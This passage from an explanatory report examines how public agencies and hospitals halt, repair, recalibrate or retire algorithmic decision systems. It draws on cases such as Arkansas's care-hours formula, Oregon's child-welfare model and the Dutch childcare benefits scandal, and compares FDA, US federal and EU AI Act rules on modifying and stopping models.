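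A single fault can also make a system both inaccurate and unjust. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud and left them to prove their innocence.

The choice of sources also affects which concerns appear most often. People submit cases to an incident repository because somebody alleges harm, so ethical concerns are bound to be common in it. Official reviews, which Redden and colleagues also used, are more likely to cover how well a system performs its task.

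Chappidi and Singh checked their results against a survey of 28 people who work on AI systems. Respondents described 12 systems their organisations had abandoned, most before launch, and 5 they thought should have been abandoned but weren't. Development problems were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, organisational problems and resource shortages in 9 each, ethical concerns in 3, and legal concerns in 1. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, and 17 cases are too few for reliable percentages. Still, the contrast with the repository is large enough to suggest that many systems are abandoned for reasons the public never hears about.

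An organisation may also leave its main reason out of its public explanation. Critics said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. Johnson and colleagues found that few organisations published any explanation, and they suspect that some had undisclosed financial reasons or pressure from shareholders.

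Some of the smaller counts are uncertain. Chappidi and Singh give two different figures for organisational problems (3 and 10 of the 91 cases) and for public or expert feedback (48 and 45). Neither discrepancy changes which factor comes first.

### What publicly known cases leave out

All three collections rely largely on cases that somebody made public. Suppose organisations halt 1,000 systems, 100 of them after a scandal and 900 quietly because of cost or low use. If the press reports 80 of the scandals and 45 of the quiet halts, a collection based on press reports will contain 125 systems, 64% of them halted after a scandal, compared with 10% of all halted systems.

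Temporary halts are also hard to find. Michigan's suspension of the sepsis alerts would not qualify for Chappidi and Singh's list, because the hospital later switched them back on. Yet a short suspension may be an operator's most useful response when the population changes suddenly.

The cases also come from different fields than the studies of adjusting models. Of the 61 systems Redden and colleagues found, 32 were in policing and law, 12 in welfare and benefits, and only 1 in health, while most studies of recalibration and retraining use hospital records. Little is therefore known about whether recalibration would have saved the welfare systems that agencies dropped, or how often hospitals quietly drop a model that no longer fits their patients.

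Neither list of factors includes a change in the local community as a separate reason. If a model worked well and then stopped fitting the people it served, Redden and colleagues would probably count it under effectiveness, and Chappidi and Singh under poor performance. Both would then group it with models that had never worked.

The collections document how halts happen better than what halts achieve. Chappidi and Singh list the effects of removing a system as a subject for future research.

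### From discovery to death

Johnson and colleagues divide the events in a campaign into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it may do harm. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing program for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about what the system does. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed formula would affect 1,200 patients.
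3. Dissemination: critics take their findings to the press, social media or the street.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers the critics, in public or in court. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an official there called her a liar, then withdrew the remark after a public outcry.
5. Decision: the owner changes the system, leaves it alone or gives it up, or a court or lawmaker forces the owner to stop.
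6. Death: the owner moves to another way of working, and people who suffered harm may seek redress.

The owners of most of the abandoned systems chose to drop them. When a court or regulator had to enforce existing law, the process took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who received home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement.

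Consumer products were halted sooner than systems that organisations use to make decisions about people. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot sees it immediately and can post a screenshot, but a family whose case was scored by a screening model may not know the model exists. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to harm where people have the least choice about being scored.

Systems that other work depends on are also harder to remove. An organisation can take down a stand-alone chatbot without changing anything else. But an agency that uses a model to set each person's hours of care can't stop using it without another way to set those hours.

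### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to set how many hours of help at home people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Many people with chronic disabilities had their hours severely cut. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain the cut to one of these people, who asked officials to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment.

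State officials resisted. The state stopped using the algorithm three years later, after a campaign by people who had lost care, their lawyers and the press, and a state court ruling that invalidated it. Officials then had to quickly devise a new process and train people to assess need. The state could have prepared a fallback while the case was in court, and Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners plan and budget for one from the start.

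Recalibration might not have settled the dispute. A formula for care hours estimates how much help people need, but it also sets how much help the state will pay for. Better local data could improve the estimate and still leave people without an explanation they could challenge.

The state had to pay $460,000 to three people who sued. Hundreds of others with similar cuts received no compensation. InterRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid nothing towards the settlement, so the case gave it little financial reason to warn other customers or change the product.

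### Child-welfare screening in Oregon

Oregon decided much more quickly once its model became a public issue. The state's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a model that predicted child maltreatment. In 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation of such tools, and Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about racial bias. Two weeks after the article, the department decided to stop using the model.

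The speed of the decision shows how much influence publicity can have, but not whether Oregon's families benefited. Rittenhouse found smaller racial gaps in Allegheny County, but the same may not have happened in Oregon, which used a different model with different staff. The department would have had better evidence for its decision if it had withheld the score for some randomly chosen reports during the four-year pilot.

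As far as Johnson and colleagues could establish, the state did not reopen closed investigations, so families whom the model had already affected did not get a second decision. If the score had wrongly led screeners to dismiss a report, stopping the model would not by itself lead anyone to review that child's case.

### England's exam grades in 2020

After exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, exam boards in England used an algorithm to standardise teachers' proposed grades. Students organised protests over the results for A-levels, the exams that most applicants need for university. The boards withdrew the algorithm's grades and issued new ones based on the teachers' assessments, including for students in other countries.

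The boards could do this quickly because they already had the fallback decision for every student, whereas Arkansas had to develop a new way of assessing need. An agency that wants to be able to reverse a model's decisions could have staff record their own judgement before they see the score, at least for some cases. These records would also provide data on how well the fallback performs.

Using the teachers' grades removed what students had objected to, but it didn't make the grades accurate. Standardisation is meant to correct for differences in how strictly teachers grade. Without it, if two students would have done equally well in the exam but one school's teachers propose an A and the other's propose a B, the student with the stricter teachers is worse off.

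### A Dutch probation tool in 2026

In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported serious faults in OxRec, which estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. Probation services use the estimates when they advise prosecutors and judges. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), someone had swapped formulas in the tool, so it had never predicted risk correctly. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of recommendations had misjudged the risk.

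In March, the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) gave parliament figures of about 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. The tool also used inputs that could lead to discrimination. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reports that the inspectorate told the probation services to fix the faults quickly or suspend the tool.

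The tool was wrong from the start, so this was not drift. Monitoring only for a decline in performance could miss an error like this, because there was no better period to compare with. Testing the tool's predictions against actual reoffending would have been more likely to find it, as would checking the software against the published formulas.

The two faults need different remedies. A programmer can put the formulas back in the right place, but deciding whether to use an input that may discriminate also requires a judgement about fairness. Removing that input may make predictions less accurate for some people. If the services suspended the tool in the meantime, their staff would have to advise judges without it.

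### Repair before abandonment

Many owners in the collection by Johnson and colleagues tried to repair a system before giving it up. Repair can work when critics object to a particular error, but it is less likely to satisfy people who object to the system's purpose. For example, a facial recognition program that makes fewer mistakes is also better at surveillance.

Johnson and colleagues describe Epic's second sepsis model as a repair made after independent researchers found flaws in the first. But Epic says it began the work before the Michigan test was published, so public criticism may not have prompted the repair.

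Testing before a full launch can make a system easier to repair or abandon. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and their review contributed to the state's decision not to adopt it. Redden and colleagues recommend such reviews. They also want agencies to examine what happened when others used similar systems, and to explain publicly how they will avoid the same failures. An agency planning to detect benefit fraud would have to explain how it will avoid false accusations like those in Australia and Michigan before buying a system.

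### Past decisions and compensation

When an organization switches off a model, the decisions it has already made with the model's help usually stand. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who dropped a system after deployment did not reconsider past decisions. Employers, for example, did not go back to the applications that hiring software had rejected. England's exam boards and Idaho were exceptions. In Idaho, the settlement guaranteed that people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut would keep receiving their original budgets.

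Most owners did not pay compensation either. The largest exception followed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning risk model to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and the model treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to the official inquiry and later findings, summarised in *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. Many fell into debt, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services removed children from their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

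Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to every falsely accused family. Frimpong cites 2021 government reports that fewer than half of the recognised victims had been paid by then. The two accounts may describe different times, or the first may describe what the government promised rather than what it had paid. If all 26,000 families received €30,000, the total would be €780 million, excluding the cost of examining their claims.

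Money can also leave much of the harm unrepaired. It can replace a benefit that an agency wrongly stopped, but it can't restore the years a family spent apart. No owner in the collection by Johnson and colleagues made amends for psychological or other non-material harm.

To reopen decisions, an agency needs records of whom the model scored, what the score was, and what staff did with it. Without them, it can't tell whose case to look at again, and people who never knew about the score are unlikely to come forward.

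### Systems that return

A supplier can sell a model to other customers after one drops it. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, after years of criticism. Palo Alto and other cities also ended their contracts, but public records later showed that the company still had contracts, many previously undisclosed, with dozens of US cities. A month after Los Angeles stopped, the company renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the prediction software.

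Ensign and colleagues found a feedback loop when they simulated PredPol. Renaming the software doesn't remove that loop, so it could occur in any city that doesn't correct its data first.

Chappidi and Singh found several other cases of systems returning after a halt. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, then resumed operations in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis and kept the rest of its product. Many practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, for example when staff had more time.

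Restarting a halted system can be reasonable if the reason for halting it no longer applies, as may have been true of Michigan's sepsis alerts. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would reconsider an abandoned system. For a model that no longer fits its community, one condition could be that it passes a test on recent local records, with results for each of the main groups it affects, even if its supplier or brand has changed.

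### What remains after a model is off

Even a permanent halt does not restore an organisation to its earlier state. Ehsan and colleagues (2022) call the lasting influence of a withdrawn algorithm its "algorithmic imprint". Johnson and colleagues explain that the imprint can include data systems built for the algorithm and changes in how staff work and what people regard as normal. For example, a school system might stop using a grading algorithm but keep collecting the data the algorithm needed.

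Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what persists after an AI system's withdrawal and continues to affect decisions, trust and skills. The paper divides it into six kinds and gives auditors a question to ask about each.

| Kind of debris | What remains | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the institution | Do people who weren't personally affected still distrust it? |
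| Accountability | Harm that nobody has to repair | Can the institution name the person responsible for repairs today? |
| Capability | Lost skills | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Data | Contaminated records | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Do staff still work as if its outputs existed? |
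| Equity | Harm to particular people | Are individuals or groups still suffering from its past decisions? |

Contaminated records are perhaps the easiest effect of a retired model to overlook. Suppose a benefit office's fraud model flagged 1,000 claimants, of whom 860 were honest. The office retires the model but leaves the flags in its files. Staff now choose whom to investigate, and each year they investigate 5% of claimants without a flag but 10% of those with one. They therefore investigate 86 of the 860 honest people instead of 43, so the retired model still causes 43 extra investigations of honest people a year.

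These flags can also bias the next model if the office trains it on the overpayments that these checks discover, through the same kind of feedback loop as in the police patrols. Deleting the old program does not prevent this. The office would have to either remove the flags from everyday files or mark them as outputs of a withdrawn model. When training a replacement, it would also have to account for who was checked.

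Loss of skill matters most when staff judgement has to replace a halted system. Radiologists who had lost skill by relying on detection software, for example, would not regain it on the day a hospital switched the software off. Before halting such software, a hospital may need to retrain staff or let them read some images without it.

### The AI debris protocol

Frimpong proposes a thirteen-step protocol for dealing with these remains. The organisation first defines what would trigger a withdrawal and who can authorise it. When it withdraws a system, it preserves the outputs and decision logs, records what the system was for and how staff actually used it, and reviews failures and near misses. It then checks its data, routines, staff skills and relations with the public for each kind of debris.

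After that, the organisation gives affected people a way to challenge past decisions and names an officer responsible for the remaining risks. It makes the corrections, tells the public what went wrong and what has changed, and archives the lessons for future purchases. Each step requires evidence that an auditor can inspect, such as an incident register or a comparison of working procedures before and after the withdrawal.

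Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works. Frimpong reports no trial of it and uses two past cases only as illustrations. The Dutch childcare scandal has an extensive public record, which documents lasting harm to families and loss of trust in government. There is almost no public record of Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which marked down applications containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project, but no independent evidence shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any such effect is an inference.

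Organisations also have good reason to avoid the protocol, because documenting their failures and naming a responsible person creates potential evidence for anyone who wants to sue them. Frimpong therefore doubts that many would adopt it voluntarily, and suggests that regulators or large buyers make it a condition of a licence or contract. The paper also recommends some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation, where people can report many mistakes without punishment. Such protection would need limits, since families in the Dutch case would reasonably object if an honest report freed the tax authority from paying them.

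### The Australian government's steps

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) gives federal agencies a shorter procedure. It covers planning, the shutdown itself and final reports. An agency must:

1. Define which parts of the system it will shut down, disable or reuse, and why.
2. Analyse how the shutdown will affect its work, the people involved and its legal duties, and identify alternatives that can keep the service running.
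3. Tell affected parties about the schedule, the reasons and the expected effects, deal with their concerns, and give them information about alternative systems.
4. Keep the records that later audits and inquiries will need, including those from the shutdown.
5. Disable the computing resources that only this system uses.
6. Securely shut down or reuse all the equipment and cloud services involved, and remove the data from them.
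7. Complete the documentation, record the lessons, and give a final report to the relevant people.

Agencies have to do much of the preparation for a halt in advance. The standard tells them to plan for keeping critical systems running during disruptions and, when they select a model, to document how to retire it. It also recommends being able to return to the last stable version if an update fails. An agency with a working earlier version may be able to avoid a complete halt if that version still fits the people it serves, but a change in the community may have made both versions unsuitable.

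The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, an addendum to the standard, adds steps for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes and remove or reuse its memory, tools and logs. An agent left running could continue to act after staff believe the system is off.

The second step would have helped in Arkansas, where officials had no replacement ready. But the procedure has no step for reopening past decisions or compensating anyone. Frimpong's protocol is stronger here because it requires a way to challenge past decisions after the system is gone. The procedure also lists the affected parties to be told as employees, partners and users. A person whose benefit claim a model has scored is often none of these, since the user is the official who reads the score. An agency could therefore follow the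 wording and still not tell the people the model affected most.

An agency that may have to correct past decisions should also save a list of the people the model flagged before it shuts anything down. If it wipes its storage first, it may no longer be able to find them. The duty to keep compliance records reduces this risk, but records that satisfy an auditor won't necessarily include every person's score and the decision that followed. The agency should keep the list where staff cannot use the old scores in new cases.

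## What law and official guidance require

An operator may need permission to recalibrate a model even when it has good evidence for doing so, and the law may require the operator to halt a model it would rather keep running. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a White House memorandum governs federal agencies' own use of AI. The European Union's AI Act covers hospitals and public offices, but as of October 2026, most of its rules on changing and stopping a model do not yet apply.

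### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer needs the FDA's authorisation to sell most higher-risk devices, and usually needs it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a federal statute has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, later changes that follow the plan need no new application.

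The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for AI. The agency reissued this guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether people or software will carry it out.
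2. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the statute. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, each tied to a test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, and authorising use in a subgroup once there is enough data about it. The agency will also consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

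A plan can include changes for a single hospital, which the FDA calls local adaptations, if it describes the local conditions that justify them. It can't change the device's intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is for) are too hard to assess in advance, so a manufacturer would probably need a new application to extend an adult sepsis alert to children.

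A manufacturer will probably need a new application before making a significant change outside the plan or skipping one of the plan's tests. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order. However, manufacturers are not required to make the planned changes, so one could have an authorised plan for recalibration, never use it, and let the model drift.

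Another rule limits bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over successive approvals. Many devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that preceded those changes. Once the FDA clears the changed version in a later application, manufacturers can use that version for comparison too.

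### A local recalibration under a plan

Suppose the alert at Clinics A and B is a regulated device whose manufacturer has authorisation for the following plan. The details are invented but follow the FDA's headings.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | One intercept for each clinic; the inputs and their weights stay the same |
| Local condition | Over a year, actual cases differ from predicted cases by more than chance would explain |
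| Limits | An intercept between −2 and 2, at most one change a year, and approval by the manufacturer's staff |
| Data | One year of local patients to fit the intercept, and the next year's patients to test it |
| Pass mark | The number of cases in the test year is within the 95% range around the corrected prediction |
| Update procedure | The clinic receives notice, new performance figures and a way to return to the old version |
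| Main risk | Missed diagnoses in the records; doctors re-examine a random sample of patients they had cleared |

In the first year, the model predicts 75 cases at Clinic B and 20 occur, which gives an intercept of −1.69. If the second year's patients are similar, the corrected model predicts 20 cases, with a 95% range of 20 ± 1.96 × √20, or about 11 to 29. If there are 23 cases, the correction passes and the manufacturer can install it without going back to the FDA.

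If there are 35 cases, the correction fails, although its prediction of 20 is much closer than the old model's 75. The manufacturer can't install it under the plan and would need a revised plan or a separate application. Until then, Clinic B has to choose between the less accurate old model and no alert. A pass mark that also compared the new version with the old one would avoid this, but the manufacturer has to include that comparison when it writes the plan.

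The plan also delays the correction by two years because Clinic B has so few cases. In the meantime, the clinic could raise its alert threshold if the authorised device already lets users set it.

The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own initiative can't rely on it. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for use in their own practice from registering as manufacturers, but it is less clear how far that exemption protects a hospital that retrains an alert for all its wards. Some software that supports doctors' decisions is not legally a device, so a hospital doesn't need a plan to adjust it.

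### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or access to services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if agencies base decisions on it in areas such as patient risk assessment, eligibility for benefits, fraud detection and crime forecasting. The Veterans Health Administration's risk score would qualify if staff relied mainly on it to make decisions about care.

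For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. Test the system before launch, if necessary by querying a supplier's closed model and observing the outputs.
2. Write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor performance and harm, including the effects of changes in the data or in the context of use.
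4. Train the staff who act on the output.
5. Keep people responsible for decisions, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Accept comments from users and the public, where appropriate, and use them in decisions about the system.

The impact assessment has to compare the AI with the agency's existing process and consider the effects of not using the AI. An agency that does this properly will already have some evidence about its fallback when it has to decide whether to halt the AI.

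Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a use does not comply, for example because it has no impact assessment, the agency must safely discontinue it, even if the model is accurate. Agencies also need a plan to suspend any high-impact system that performs poorly until they fix it, and must stop using it altogether if they can't reduce the risk enough. The memorandum sets no figure for poor performance, so an agency can keep using a weak model with complete paperwork until it judges the model too weak.

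An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, confirm each year that it is still valid, and publish a summary. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the 2024 memorandum, which this one replaced, also had a waiver process. Pilots limited in scale and duration are also exempt from the practices, and people should be able to opt out of them when possible. The exemption sets no maximum length for a pilot, which could matter because Oregon's pilot of its child-welfare model lasted four years.

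Vought defines a "significant modification" unusually broadly, including any change in the conditions or context of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading, even if nobody has altered the software. On that reading, an agency would have to reassess a locked model if its mix of claimants had changed a great deal. The FDA's plans, by contrast, cover only changes to the device.

The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant model can't sue under it. Enforcement depends on the agencies and the budget office. The memorandum also doesn't cover state or local governments, so it wouldn't apply to Allegheny County's screening tool or Arkansas's formula for care hours.

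### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital or council that buys a model is normally a deployer. Most duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

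Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, even if only the current user keeps using the system. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Such documentation resembles the FDA's plan, and the recalibration at Clinic B could go into either.

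Article 25(1) matters most for local fine-tuning. A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if a deployer makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

Correcting a model's intercept within limits that the provider documented is not a substantial adjustment. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights without the provider's involvement could easily be substantial, because it can affect accuracy, and the Act sets requirements for accuracy. An unplanned intercept correction is harder to classify because it changes every risk the model reports but not the ranking of patients. The Act requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidelines on which adjustments are substantial.

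The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept these tests but made it easier to take over as provider. The original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. Refusing can lead to a fine. But a provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A council that turned a general text model with such a restriction into a tool for assessing benefit claims would not be entitled to that help.

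If a system continues to learn after sale, Article 15 requires its provider to design it to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The wording clearly covers a model that updates itself. It is less clear whether it covers a council that retrains a fraud model by hand each year on the cases the model selected, though the loop is mathematically the same.

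To check whether fine-tuning has harmed a particular ethnic group, an operator may need sensitive data that privacy law protects. The European Union now lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and may not share it with anyone else. Small clinics therefore can't use this permission to pool their patients' sensitive records, although they might be able to compare totals.

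### Who must stop a system under the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard an output, decide not to use the system, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Under Article 26, if a hospital deploying a system has reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the hospital must suspend use and inform both the provider and the supervising authority. The underlying definition of risk refers to harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so an occasional false alert doesn't trigger this duty. But the Act doesn't require the hospital to compare the system with its fallback before suspending it, so a suspension could satisfy the law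 and still harm patients.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor each system throughout its lifetime, partly with data from deployers. If a provider has reason to believe that a system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to repair, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

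If a company does not act, the Commission's AI Office can order corrective measures for the systems it supervises. It can then impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

### Dates and older systems

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the AI Act as in force, but its duties for high-risk AI systems start later. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

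| High-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in the Act, such as deciding on benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system whose design changes significantly after the relevant date above | When it changes |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
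| Other older system with an unchanged design | No date |

Articles 43 and 72 of the AI Act have not been postponed, but they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. Nobody can yet enforce the duty to suspend a risky system or the rule that treats a deployer as a provider. The medical rules may also change before they take effect, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and the Act's requirements can be limited.

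The exemption for older systems covers a whole model, so a manufacturer that sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A private hospital could therefore install a 2027 model in 2030 for patients the model never suited, and the high-risk duties would not apply. They would apply if the manufacturer redesigned the model to suit those patients. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change in design with a substantial modification, so a minor recalibration should not end the exemption. But the exemption still gives manufacturers a reason to avoid larger changes that an ageing model needs.

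If the Dutch probation tool with the swapped formulas counts as a high-risk AI system, the delay could have left the public bodies using it without a duty to suspend it under the Act until August 2030. The Dutch inspectorate was able to intervene in 2026 without the Act.

### Fine-tuning general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for language models that can do many different tasks, and these have applied since August 2025. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission explained when somebody who fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of a new one. The rough threshold is fine-tuning that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original.

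Hardly any hospital or council will reach the threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. For a model of the same size, computing power grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a third would be 5 trillion. The German radiotherapy clinic that trained a model on 14,479 of its letters would have used about 14 million tokens per pass, at 1,000 tokens a letter, so it would need about 350,000 passes to reach the threshold.

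This threshold determines only who counts as the provider of the general-purpose model. If a council fine-tunes a language model on a few hundred old cases and uses it to recommend who should lose a benefit, it has probably created a high-risk system. The council would then have a provider's duties under Article 25, however little computing power it used.

### A small hospital or council that fine-tunes a purchased model

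The table compares what each organisation must do after fine-tuning a purchased model on its own data.

| Organisation and model | If the supplier planned the change | If the supplier did not plan it |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital, regulated medical device | Follow the supplier's authorised plan; no new application | The supplier would probably need a new application before making the change; the position of a hospital acting alone is unclear |
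| US federal clinic or benefit office, high-impact AI | Test and monitor the new version, and reassess its impact if the change is significant | The same |
| US county or city, benefit or child-welfare model | Neither federal regime applies; state law and local rules decide | The same |
| EU hospital, high-risk medical device | Remain a deployer, follow the instructions and monitor | If the change is substantial, become the provider and obtain a new conformity assessment |
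| EU council, high-risk benefit model | Remain a deployer, follow the instructions and monitor | If the change is substantial, become the provider and carry out a new conformity assessment |

The last two rows describe the AI Act once its duties apply. EU hospitals need to consider the question before 2028, because EU medical device law already places a manufacturer's obligations on anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

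Becoming a provider would also be harder for a hospital than for a council. The Act lets the provider of a benefit model carry out the conformity assessment itself, so a council would mainly need staff who can test the model and write the documentation. An outside body must assess a medical device that is high-risk under the Act, and few small hospitals could afford that for one alert.

A US federal office has the most freedom to fine-tune because it needs no outside approval, but it has to judge its own work. For the hospitals and the EU council, much depends on a plan that the supplier wrote before the sale. A buyer that expects its community to change can ask, before signing, whether the plan covers local recalibration or fine-tuning, which data and tests it requires, and whether a site with 20 cases a year could ever pass those tests.

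## Ethical arguments about continuous adaptation and stopping

A hospital that adjusts an alert within its supplier's authorised plan complies with the law, but its patients may still object that the same test results would have given them a different score at another hospital, or at the same one a year ago. If the hospital leaves the alert unchanged, patients whom the alert serves badly also have a complaint.

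### Different scores for patients with the same records

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, discuss medical models that keep learning after launch. Such a model changes over time, and copies of it at different hospitals grow apart. They think earlier writers paid too little attention to the differences between copies. Their worry about fairness amounts to the following argument, although they leave premise 3 unstated:

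1. Copies that learn from different hospitals' data will come to give different outputs for identical records.
2. Some copies will be less accurate or more biased than others, and some may stop improving while the rest get better.
3. The hospital that a patient happens to use doesn't justify worse care.
4. Therefore, letting copies diverge can be unjust to patients at the hospitals with the worse copies.

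Hatherley and Sparrow themselves give the best reply, that a single model for everybody also performs unequally. It may suit only the largest group, or no group very well, a problem known as aggregation bias. Making every hospital use the same version can therefore favour dominant groups over marginalised ones.

Patients with the same records can have different risks, so giving them the same score does not always treat them alike. The local correction at Clinic B, for example, gives patients lower scores than those with the same records get at Clinic A, because the condition is rarer at Clinic B and its patients' real risks are lower. But copies of the model can also diverge by chance, as when a small hospital sees a few unusual cases. The objection is therefore much stronger against differences that come from chance than against those that match real risks.

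Regulators would also have to watch every copy. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that more copies make it more likely that one will fail badly and discredit the rest. If each of 100 independent copies had a 1% chance of serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. A single shared model with the same 1% chance would fail less often, but each failure would affect all 100 hospitals, so the average number of hospitals affected per year would be the same.

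Hospitals can keep their models from diverging through federated learning, which trains one model on many hospitals' data without moving the records. Hospitals that can't afford the equipment have to choose between accepting differences between their models and doing without a model that learns.

Change over time seems easier to defend. Later patients often receive better medicine than earlier ones, and few people call that an injustice. Hatherley and Sparrow accept such change if regulation ensures that outcomes improve, though an average improvement can still leave some patients worse off.

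Continuous adaptation also complicates consent. Doctors don't normally tell patients which software informed a recommendation, so Hatherley and Sparrow see little new to disclose when a model only advises. They do see a problem with systems that help to deliver treatment, such as surgical robots. A patient who returns a year later, or moves to another hospital, may face different risks from the same product, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what they are. A defender could answer that surgeons also differ and change, and that patients usually consent on the basis of average risks, though a surgeon can at least tell the patient about a new technique. Consent is hardly the right test for a fraud model or a child-welfare score, because people can't decline to be scored, whether or not the model changes. Notice and a way to appeal would protect them better.

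### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for a problem facing staff who use a changing model: even experts can't say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same inputs. For example, a doctor enters the symptoms and history of two patients who are identical in every relevant way, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The doctor can't tell whether the model has got better or worse for such patients. An official would have the same difficulty explaining to a claimant why her fraud score had doubled when nothing in her life had changed.

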